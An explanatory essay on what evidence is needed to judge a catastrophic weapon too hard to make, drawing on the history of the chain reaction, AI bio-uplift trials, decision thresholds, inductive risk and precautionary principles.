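# How much evidence is needed to conclude that a catastrophic weapon is too hard to make

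## What it means to say that a weapon is too hard to make

An infeasibility claim is a claim that a stated actor could not acquire a stated capability within a stated time and budget. People make such claims about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and governments and AI companies rely on them when deciding which dangers to prepare for. A famous early example concerns atomic energy. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke at a scientific meeting in Leicester about a quarter of a century of work on turning one element into another, and warned his audience not to expect power from it. Such expectations were "the merest moonshine", according to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report of the meeting in the journal *Nature*.

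Rutherford had good grounds. The year before, two of his colleagues had built a machine that fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts of energy, but only one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus, as Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) explain in *Nuclear Fission*. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the machine used roughly six million times as much energy as the splits released. Rutherford could not foresee any improvement to the known processes that would turn this loss into a gain.

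Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. By his own account, he thought of an answer while crossing a street that autumn. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would keep reacting by itself. One neutron would become two, then four, and eighty doublings would give about 10²⁴. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them as they repel protons. Rutherford's arithmetic about proton beams did not apply to such a reaction, because it needed no beam.

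Szilard knew of no element that behaved this way. The device in his 1934 patent would mostly not have worked, and a sensible physicist could have set it aside. Then, in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons yields barium, an element about half its weight, and physicists soon worked out that the nucleus was splitting. On 2 December 1942, nine years after the moonshine remark, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

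### Four claims that sound alike

What Rutherford got wrong depends on which version of his 1933 remark one reads. In *The Times*, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he was talking about "these processes", meaning the bombardment of atoms with protons. Badash and colleagues give a version qualified by "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Both of these narrower claims were correct. According to a 1939 biography, he added that physicists would probably never control atomic energy to any commercial purpose, and that prediction failed.

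(He may not have meant any of it. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction also quotes, argues that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and played the prospect down on purpose. Around 1930 Rutherford had told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether this was a real intuition or idle talk. If Jenkin is right, an expert's public dismissal was poor evidence even of what the expert thought.)

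People who call a weapon too hard to make may be claiming any of these things:

- Physics forbids it.
- Nobody can do it yet.
- This actor cannot do it.
- This tool does not make it easier.

A claim that physics forbids a weapon covers every method of making it, including those nobody has thought of. It therefore needs a well-tested law that applies to all of them, and a list of methods that fail is not enough. Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, thought he had such a law. He argued that "man is powerless to do any titanic physical damage", since measurements of atomic masses showed that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up, and these make up less than one per cent of matter. Badash and colleagues point out that he missed the energy light nuclei release when they fuse, and that one per cent of the minable crust is a great deal of material. Rutherford once reassured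 a friend with a different argument, that if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". This argument doesn't rule out reactions that would occur only in something engineers assembled.

A claim that nobody can make a weapon yet is based on a survey of present methods, so it goes out of date. Shortly before the discovery of fission, H. C. Dickinson of the US National Bureau of Standards classed the use of atomic energy as "possible, but unattainable practically", because particle accelerators were so inefficient. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had given a better answer in 1934. He was as negative as Dickinson about the methods of the day, but he also identified the discovery that would overturn his conclusion, four years before it was made. He said that using atomic energy looked like science fiction with charged particles, but that if somebody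 found a reaction in which neutrons released further neutrons, "one is all set".

When a claim is about a particular actor, the physics may be long settled, and the evidence has to cover the actor's training, money, materials and time, and how much they must hide. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) separates lone actors, who have little expertise or laboratory practice, from organised groups, which can pool skills and equipment. It treats insiders as a further case because they already have the access that others would have to obtain. Proof that an amateur working alone would fail is weak evidence that a group of five, including a trained microbiologist, would also fail.

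To show that a tool doesn't help people make a weapon, a trial has to compare people who use the tool with people who don't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Some used Beam, a new AI model, and others used Kimi K3, a rival. The report concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices, and it cites the small sample and one extreme result as the reason it can't conclude more. But the trial compared the models only with each other, so it can't show whether either one helps more than having no model. The small sample and the outlier are also reasons to doubt a finding of no uplift, just as they would be reasons to doubt a finding of uplift. The developers add that the trial involved no laboratory work and was only one input to their assessment.

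Knowing how much a tool helps an actor is not enough to tell whether that actor can make the weapon. A chatbot may help a novice a lot without enabling them to succeed, and it may add nothing for a well-equipped state that can already make the weapon.

### Claims that nobody can test

The claim "Terrorists could never make a biological weapon" is too vague to test because it leaves out the group, the budget and the date. If a group with a million dollars and two biologists succeeded after six years, a defender of the claim could reply that these were not ordinary terrorists, or that so much money was unusual, and nothing in the original wording would prove the defender wrong. If a group failed after six months, a critic could say that it gave up too early.

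Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) show how to fill in the blanks in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They want anyone who tests whether an AI model helps an attacker to fix five things in advance: who the attacker is, what information the attacker has without the model, which parts of an attack the test covers, how experts will score the results, and what result will count as a real effect. In their own study, a "non-expert" in biology had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject, the alternative to the model was ordinary internet search, and the attacks had to aim at a hundred or more casualties. Readers can object to each of these choices, but they can see whom the study leaves out, such as people with no biology training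 or with a doctorate, which they can't do with the sentence about terrorists.

In a sceptical review of research on AI and biological risk, Sara Hooker and colleagues similarly ask for a sound account of how the harm would come about and a robust way to test it. They judged that the tools available when they wrote posed no immediate risk, but they also described the studies behind the debate as immature and often speculative. Much of the review is about how thin the evidence of danger is, which does not amount to good evidence of safety.

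### Two errors, and who has to prove what

A false dismissal is the error of judging a capability out of reach when it is within reach, and a false alarm is the reverse. The history of the chain reaction includes both. Anyone who took Rutherford to mean "never" made a false dismissal. Szilard raised a false alarm when he suspected that beryllium could sustain a chain reaction. His error came from the incorrect figure that physicists then used for the mass of helium.

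Wrongly concluding that a weapon can be made rarely does as much harm as wrongly concluding that it is too hard to make. A false alarm leads people to spend money on precautions or give up useful research for nothing. A false dismissal leaves them unprepared for the weapon, so dismissing a more destructive weapon requires stronger evidence.

People arguing about such evidence often confuse the burden of proof with the standard of proof, which lawyers keep separate. The burden determines which side must supply evidence and loses if it does not, while the standard determines how strong that evidence must be. In an English criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden and must make the jury sure of guilt. The claimant in a civil case also carries the burden, but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

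People often assign the burden of proof about weapons without saying so. Where nobody has looked, "There is no evidence that amateurs could do this" places the burden on those who fear that amateurs could, even though it sounds like a finding. The developers' conclusion about Beam works in much the same way, because they took the lack of a positive finding as reassurance when the trial was too small to show much. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the research, says that AI developers have been unable to exclude that their models would help novices to make weapons. A developer who adds safeguards for that reason has put the burden on the claim of safety. Two people can agree on who bears the burden and still disagree about the standard of proof, if one would accept a written test and the other would require a year of laboratory trials.

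### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The usual explanation for why a determined group with the right documents would still fail is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain by practice and that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that there are things "that we know but cannot tell". His example was riding a bicycle. People who can ride know how to keep their balance but cannot say how they do it, and may believe a completely false theory of it. A teacher can give instructions, but the pupil still has to keep trying until they discover what the teacher was unable to say. Polanyi thought that medical students learn diagnosis in the same way, from patients as well as from the textbook's list of symptoms.

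*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes a definition by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi that brought the idea of tacit knowledge to weapons. They define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so people cannot pass it on effectively by documents alone. This covers both knowledge that nobody has written down and knowledge that may be impossible to write down. A baker who always warms the bowl but forgets to put this in the recipe has the first kind, and a single question would bring it out. Knowing how to balance on a bicycle is the second kind, because no question will extract it. If most of the know-how behind a weapon is like the baker's, the barrier is fairly low, and it disappears permanently once somebody writes that know-how down.

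The need for skill became a common reason for calling weapons hard to make, partly because secrecy has often failed. Soviet spies took American bomb documents during the Second World War, as Carrigan recounts, and much technical information has since been published. If the information is available but few groups have the weapons, there must be another obstacle. Lack of skill is an obvious possibility, though lack of interest is another. The argument is even stronger for biological weapons. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)* contrasts them with nuclear weapons, for which states can guard the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction. The starting materials of a biological weapon occur in nature, which leaves skill as one of the main obstacles.

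The argument is weak because tacit skills can't be put into words, so nobody can list them in advance. Someone who invokes tacit knowledge may never have to say which skill is missing, and the claim then becomes as hard to test as the one about terrorists. A better version names a task and points to people who had the documents but not the practice, and who failed at it.

### Uplift, and why AI reopened the question

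An AI model, unlike a textbook, can try to answer a question about what has just gone wrong in an experiment, so it might supply some of the know-how that simply hasn't been written down. Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because what is called tacit knowledge consists of separate abilities, many of which a model can describe in words. Their historical example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training and taught himself to build a bomb, largely from online sources. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate.

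Breivik's case refutes the idea that technical work of this kind always requires formal training. But it is a single success, in chemistry, and doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Nor does accurate guidance from a model show that a novice could follow it and get a working result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This supports Polanyi, in that people learned more from watching than from reading. It fits poorly with MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, because a video is an impersonal document that anyone can copy.

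Such trials try to measure uplift, which is how much a tool improves a person's performance over what they could do without it. The result depends on what the person has to use instead. In an invented example, a novice has a 1 per cent chance of completing a task with a library card, 3 per cent with internet search, 6 per cent with an AI model that is already public, and 7 per cent with a new one. The new model's uplift is six percentage points over the library card, four over search and one over the public model. Gupta and colleagues compare with public tools such as search, while the Beam trial compared with a rival model. If every developer compares a new model with the last one released, each can truthfully report a small uplift while the total uplift keeps growing.

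Good output does not by itself show uplift. Gupta and colleagues found that plans written with a model's help sometimes earned expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. Across the research as a whole, Chan and colleagues find more uplift in computer work than in laboratory work. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people faster or lets unskilled people begin, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and it is unclear whether current tests overstate or understate the risk.

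The evidence for judging whether a catastrophic weapon is too hard to make includes calculations from physical theory, the record of earlier forecasts, and the histories of states and groups that tried to build such weapons. For AI, it also includes experiments with novices, models that multiply the probabilities of passing each obstacle, and the published judgements of AI companies.

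## How the stakes change the evidence required

A government needs stronger evidence to dismiss a weapon as too hard to make when precautions would prevent more harm or cost less.

Suppose that precautions cost C, that the weapon would cause an average loss of L if it is feasible, and that the precautions would avert a share r of this loss. If the weapon is feasible with probability p, the precautions save p × r × L on average. They are worth taking when this saving exceeds their cost, which happens when

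p > C / (rL)

If the precautions cost $100 million, the loss is $100 billion and r is 0.5, the precautions would save $50 billion if the weapon is feasible. Since $100 million is 0.2 per cent of $50 billion, the government should pay for them if it thinks there is more than one chance in 500 that the weapon is feasible. An official who is 99 per cent sure that the weapon is too hard to make should still want the precautions, because the remaining chance is one in 100.

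This applies what the philosopher Jeffrey called the Bayes criterion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Under it, someone choosing between actions multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. Jeffrey used it to explain why Plato's Socrates defends looking for knowledge that may be impossible to find. If knowledge is worth 1,000 units and the search takes little effort, searching can be rational even when the chance of success is one in a thousand.

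### What a null result is worth

The evidence has to bring the probability that the weapon is feasible down to the threshold, so the amount needed also depends on the starting probability. Suppose the official starts by giving the weapon a 10 per cent chance of being feasible. The odds that it is too hard to make are then 9 to 1, and they must rise to 499 to 1 to reach the threshold of 0.2 per cent. New evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the weapon is too hard to make, divided by the probability of seeing it if the weapon is feasible. The official therefore needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 55. An official who started at 1 per cent would need a ratio of only about 5, and one who started at 50 per cent would need 499.

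People often cite a null result, a study that found no statistically significant effect, to justify dismissing a weapon as too hard to make. Suppose a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the weapon is feasible if it is (the study's statistical power) and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive if it isn't. It will then give a null result 95 per cent of the time if the weapon is too hard to make and 20 per cent of the time if it is feasible, so each null result divides the odds that the weapon is feasible by 95/20, or 4.75. One null result lowers the official's probability from 10 per cent to 2.3 per cent, a second lowers it to 0.5 per cent, and a third lowers it to 0.1 per cent, which is finally below the threshold.

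A positive result from the same study would be much stronger evidence than a negative one. It is 16 times as likely if the weapon is feasible as if it isn't (80 per cent divided by 5 per cent), and would raise the probability of feasibility from 10 to 64 per cent. Researchers often design studies around these two figures, accepting a 20 per cent chance of missing a real effect in order to hold false positives to 5 per cent. That suits a scientist who wants to keep false discoveries out of the journals, but not an official deciding whether to dismiss a catastrophic weapon, because missing a real effect is usually the worse mistake in that decision.

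The table below varies the loss and keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Loss if the weapon is feasible | Take precautions if the probability exceeds | Factor needed to dismiss, starting from 10% | Independent null results needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20% | none | 0 |
| $10 billion | 2% | 5.4 | 2 |
| $100 billion | 0.2% | 55 | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 0.02% | 555 | 5 |
| $10 trillion | 0.002% | 5,555 | 6 |

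A loss ten times as large calls for evidence ten times as strong, but for only one or two more studies, because the factors from independent studies multiply. In practice studies are rarely independent. Researchers copy one another's tasks and recruit similar volunteers. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that all the studies share a flaw that hides a real effect, such as a task much harder than the real one. Three null results then supply a factor of 17, where independent ones would supply 107, and no number of further studies can bring the factor above 20. The official can never reach 55 by repeating the same kind of study. (A theoretical calculation has a similar ceiling, set by the chance of a mistake in the argument.)

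Small studies are weak for a different reason, which is their low statistical power. If a study has only a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, a null result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.4, and the official would need 14 such results.

These figures are all invented. For the result to hold, L has to be the average loss if the weapon is feasible, after allowing for the chance that nobody tries to make it. Using the loss from the worst attack imaginable would make the threshold too low. The study also has to test the claim in question, and its power has to be calculated for the smallest effect that would matter.

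The rule also treats a loss of $100 billion as exactly a hundred times as bad as a loss of $1 billion, though some people would give the larger loss extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two separate reasons for concentrating on the worst case: it is prudent to assume unfavourable probabilities when nobody can assign precise ones, and worse outcomes deserve more attention even when their probabilities are known. Either reason would lower the threshold, so dismissal would require more evidence.

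### Inductive risk

Between 1948 and 1965, philosophers debated in a series of papers the separate question of whether scientists themselves should let the stakes affect their standard of proof. The debate concerned what Carl Hempel named inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) is the best-known statement of the view that the evidence required depends on the stakes. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How sure we need to be, Rudner wrote, "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". He argued that we should demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He also wondered what probability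 the scientists who built the first atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project had demanded for the hypothesis that their first explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to others. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the vaccine is safe than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. If the scientist declares it safe or unsafe, the declaration will rest on the wrong standard for one of them. Choosing the stricter standard doesn't solve this, because it would be too strict for the vet.

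Suppose a weapon would cause a loss of $100 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of being feasible. Training hospital staff to recognise an attack costs $1 million and would avert a thousandth of the loss, so it is worth doing if the weapon's chance of being feasible is above 1 per cent. A stockpile of medicines costs $10 billion and would avert half of the loss, so it is worth buying only if that chance is above 20 per cent. Hospitals and the treasury can both use the figure of 5 per cent, but an expert who announced that the weapon is too hard to make would mislead the hospitals, and one who announced that it is feasible would mislead the treasury.

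Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

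Douglas (2000) gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. People act on what scientists say because scientists have authority, and scientists, like anyone else, are responsible for the foreseeable results of being wrong. They also make risky choices long before they report a probability, and the people who use the figure never see those choices. Her example was research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer, including a two-year rat study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists have examined the female rats' liver slides at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. Seven pathologists did the last count in 1990 at the paper industry's request. When they couldn't agree, they took votes and treated four out of seven as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their count.

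A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers than one who calls every doubtful growth malignant. In a study of rats given dioxin, hiding which rats received it would normally keep this tendency from affecting the comparison, but the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so a pathologist could tell which rats had received them. Experts who score a novice's plan for making a weapon must also decide how to count plans that might or might not work, and the final percentage won't show how they counted them.

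Douglas also discussed the lowest dose in the study, at which the rats had no significant increase in tumours. There were only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect an increase of one percentage point, but some scientists took the result as evidence of a safe dose. A few failed attempts to make a weapon are weak evidence for the same reason. If one attempt in a hundred would succeed, there is a 60 per cent chance that fifty attempts would all fail, so fifty failures in a row favour dismissal by a factor of only about 1.7. The official who needs a factor of 55 would have to see about 400 failures in a row.

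The stakes determine how much evidence is enough and which way to lean in a doubtful case, but they are not themselves evidence. Douglas agreed with Hempel that how bad a weapon would be has no bearing on whether anyone can make it. Jeffrey's advice to report a probability instead of a verdict is still useful, because a probability serves more people, but the scientist also has to disclose the choices behind it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts the criticism of Rudner's original argument and repairs the argument for scientists who advise governments. In her view, these scientists cannot avoid value judgements when they communicate their results.

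### Precautionary principles and the burden of proof

Jeffrey's method requires a probability. Precautionary principles, which come mostly from environmental policy, are proposals for what to do when nobody can give a good estimate of one. Their supporters cite cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it damaged the lungs, and the proof often came too late to prevent serious harm (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Precautionary Principles*).

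Versions of the precautionary principle differ over who bears the burden of proof. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't place the burden on anyone. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone who takes no precautions can still comply by giving a different excuse. The Wingspread statement of 1998, which scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote at a conference in the United States, puts the burden on whoever proposes the activity. It doesn't set the standard of proof the proposer must meet, though its critics sometimes take it to require proving safety with certainty.

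The Wingspread approach works for weapons when somebody can bear the burden of proof, such as a company about to release an AI model or a laboratory about to publish a method. Terrorists don't ask for approval, so in their case the burden has to fall on either the officials who would drop a precaution or the people who would pay for one. A principle about "proponents" doesn't help to choose between them.

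Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes about climate change, proposed a stricter principle in 2006. It starts from maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is a poor general rule. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, and gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Jeffrey had called a close relative of it an unprofitable extreme of caution, though he thought it might be right in some conditions that nobody had yet described. Gardiner, adapting an argument by the political philosopher John Rawls, described some. He would use maximin only when

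- nobody knows the probabilities, or estimates of them are very insecure;
- the people deciding care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and
- the threats are realistic.

In the running example, the worst case is a loss of $50.1 billion with precautions and $100 billion without them, so maximin selects the precautions. It would do so whether the weapon had a 10 per cent chance of being feasible or a 0.01 per cent chance. Extra evidence of difficulty makes no difference until it shows that the threat is unrealistic. When somebody claims that a weapon is too hard to make, the decision therefore depends almost entirely on Gardiner's fourth condition, that the threat be realistic. Those who want precautions bear the burden of showing this, and once they have, the other side can't defeat their case by showing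 that the threat is improbable.

According to Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree that it covers only realistic possibilities. They disagree about how much evidence makes a possibility realistic, which Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. If the bar is very low, every activity counts as a threat, but if it is high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

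The second condition is also a problem. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, object that Rawls could stipulate that the safe option was acceptable because he was describing a thought experiment. Real precautions can be expensive and may carry catastrophic risks themselves. Restrictions on research with dangerous viruses might prevent an attack but also delay a vaccine against a natural pandemic.

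Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle forbids every course of action, because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who creates a risk, and every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. He thought people should reject it "because it leads in no direction at all". Neil Manson had made a similar argument in 2002 about what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the bare possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. Turner and Hartzell explain his argument by comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the punishment for unbelief might be eternal. But God might instead punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, a remedy could always cause a catastrophe, in which case the catastrophe principle forbids the remedy it requires. For example,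 a secret programme to find out whether terrorists could make a certain virus might cause an accident, or might train the person who later makes it.

Both objections succeed against principles that require only a possibility of harm. They are much weaker against a rule that weighs probabilities, because the calculation can include the harm that precautions might do. Suppose the $100 million programme has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. That adds $100 million to its average cost and raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. If the chance were one in twenty, the programme would be worth running only if the weapon had more than a 10 per cent chance of being feasible. Daniel Steel, who defends precaution, has a test that works without exact figures. The version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it, and among the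 precautions that pass, people should choose the cheapest.

Cautious decision rules can disagree, so a government that promises only to be careful has not yet chosen one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding a chemical might save it, but the lake might also recover or die whatever anyone does. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Maximin recommends leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome is losing it and also harming the animals. A rule that minimises the greatest possible regret recommends adding the chemical.

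### Objections to letting the stakes decide

If a small probability of a large loss justifies precautions, a tiny probability of a vast loss seems to justify anything. An advocate who can't show that a weapon is likely can always argue for precautions by describing a worse one. Capping the loss, L, at the destruction of everything doesn't help much. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, a precaution that costs $100 million and would avert half of the loss is worth taking even when the chance of that loss is one in 400 million.

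Gardiner and Hopster would reply that such a threat isn't realistic. This is sensible, but it leaves open what counts as realistic. A better reply is that the money has other uses. A government with $100 million to spend should compare all the things it could do with it, and a better-established threat that is nearly as bad will usually deserve the money more than a one-in-400-million threat. Manson's point is also strongest here, because at such odds nobody can tell whether a precaution is more likely to prevent the catastrophe or to cause it. People who dismiss the threat have the same difficulty, since they have no evidence that could establish a probability that low either.

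False alarms can also do more harm than wasting money. American work on the atomic bomb began largely because Szilard and other refugees feared that Germany would build one first. Germany never came close, but by 1949 both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. So a public warning can raise the chance of an attack, and a weapons programme started as a precaution can create the danger it was meant to prevent.

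These costs belong in C, and including them affects which precautions make sense more than whether to take any. A war that costs $1 trillion is not worth fighting to avert half of a $100 billion loss, even if the weapon is certainly feasible. Monitoring sewage for unusual viruses provokes nobody and also helps against natural outbreaks. If it costs $100 million and saves $60 million in ordinary illness, its net cost is $40 million, and in the running example it is worth having at any probability above 0.08 per cent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the preference for such "dual purpose" policies to Chisholm and Clarke, who had climate change in mind.

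The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on any estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they considered how a forecaster might justify one. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there are no earlier extinctions by AI to count, and there is no theory from which to calculate the chance. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting an unprecedented event. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

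The objection is strong against precise figures for unprecedented events, but weaker for many weapons, because researchers can observe parts of the problem, such as how often novices complete a laboratory task or how many past groups failed. An official who decides against a $100 million precaution is also assuming that the probability is too low to justify it, even without stating a number.

A rough range is often enough. If informed estimates run from 1 to 20 per cent, all of them are above the 0.2 per cent threshold, and it doesn't matter which is right. If they run from 0.01 to 5 per cent, they fall on both sides of the threshold and can't settle the decision. It is then reasonable to start with cheaper measures and pay for better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to this. Their criticism is strongest when L is so large that the decision depends on whether the probability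 is one in a million or one in a hundred million.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a version of this dispute over AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the evidence dilemma. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises the problem: governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting without enough of it has its own risks. A United Nations scientific panel argued against waiting more bluntly in July 2026. Its press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), said that policymakers need evidence, but by the time it is clear "it may be too late to act on it".

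The calculation can include the cost of waiting for more evidence. Suppose that the $100 billion loss in the running example would be spread evenly over ten years, and that the government wants to wait a year for a better study. If the weapon has a 2 per cent chance of being feasible, a year without precautions costs $100 million on average (2 per cent of half of $10 billion). The study could save at most the $100 million that the precautions cost, so at 2 per cent or above, waiting can't save money on average, however good the study is. At 0.3 per cent, the year's delay costs $15 million on average, and waiting may well be worth it.

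In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticized setting the standard of proof so high that regulation never starts. They gave the example of tobacco companies, which spent decades calling for more research on smoking while people died of it. They also argued that the evidence on AI is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose about their systems and researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure. A lack of published evidence may therefore mean only that nobody with the necessary access has looked, or that somebody looked and didn't publish the findings. They proposed fifteen aims for regulation that would produce evidence, including requirements to document and report on AI systems.

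On the other side, Rishi Bommasani and many colleagues called in 2024 for policy based on a scientific understanding of how much risk AI adds beyond existing tools. Rules based on speculation may burden useful research and miss the real dangers. But these researchers still wanted governments to act. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and a group of co-authors asked for rules that generate evidence, including more disclosure of companies' safety practices and protection for outside researchers who test their models.

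Both sides therefore want governments to make companies reveal more, and this is the easiest demand to justify from the stakes. Suppose a reporting rule costs $1 million and, by giving earlier warning, would avert one per cent of a $100 billion loss. The rule is worth having if the probability that the danger is real is above 0.1 per cent. A ban on releasing a type of model might cost $20 billion in lost benefits and avert half of the loss, so that probability would have to be above 40 per cent to justify it. It is therefore consistent to demand strong evidence before a ban and very little before a reporting rule, because the standard in both cases is that the expected loss averted exceeds the cost.

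The burden of proof affects who gathers the evidence. If a model counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its developer has a reason not to investigate, since anything it found could only lead to restrictions. When the developer must instead show, to a stated standard, that the model doesn't enable anyone to make a catastrophic weapon, the company that knows most about the model has to pay for the tests.

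## Calculations that a catastrophe cannot happen

A calculation from well-tested physics can support a far lower estimate of the risk of a catastrophe than any experiment or historical record could. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes made in CERN's new collider would destroy the Earth. If that number is right, the risk needs no further study.

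Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued against taking such figures at face value. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument might not be. To get the probability that matters for a decision, they combine both cases:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the argument is sound.

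- P(X) is the overall probability of the catastrophe.
- P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(not A) the probability that it is flawed. They add up to 1.
- P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the number in the safety report.
- P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report's estimate of the risk is one in a billion, there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 per cent if the argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The overall risk is therefore about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's estimate. It would still be about one in 100,000 if the report's estimate were 10⁻⁴⁰ or zero.

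Allowing for mistakes raises a tiny estimate of risk, even though a flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report says. If the report puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, but it can be higher by far more.

The correction doesn't always affect the decision. For the $100 billion weapon in the earlier example, precautions were worth taking if the chance was above one in 500, and one in 100,000 is still far below that. The correction matters when the possible loss is much larger, or when the argument's chance of being wrong is much higher than one in 1,000.

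### How often arguments are flawed

Nobody keeps statistics on failed safety arguments, so Ord and colleagues looked at retracted papers and arithmetic mistakes instead. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one and ten in 1,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treated this as a minimum, because a journal retracts a paper only after somebody notices a serious flaw. For simple arithmetic, they looked at hospital staff, who give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, although a mistake could kill the patient. People who assess risks are probably more careful with numbers, but Ord and colleagues doubted that they were many orders of magnitude better, and suggested a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations.

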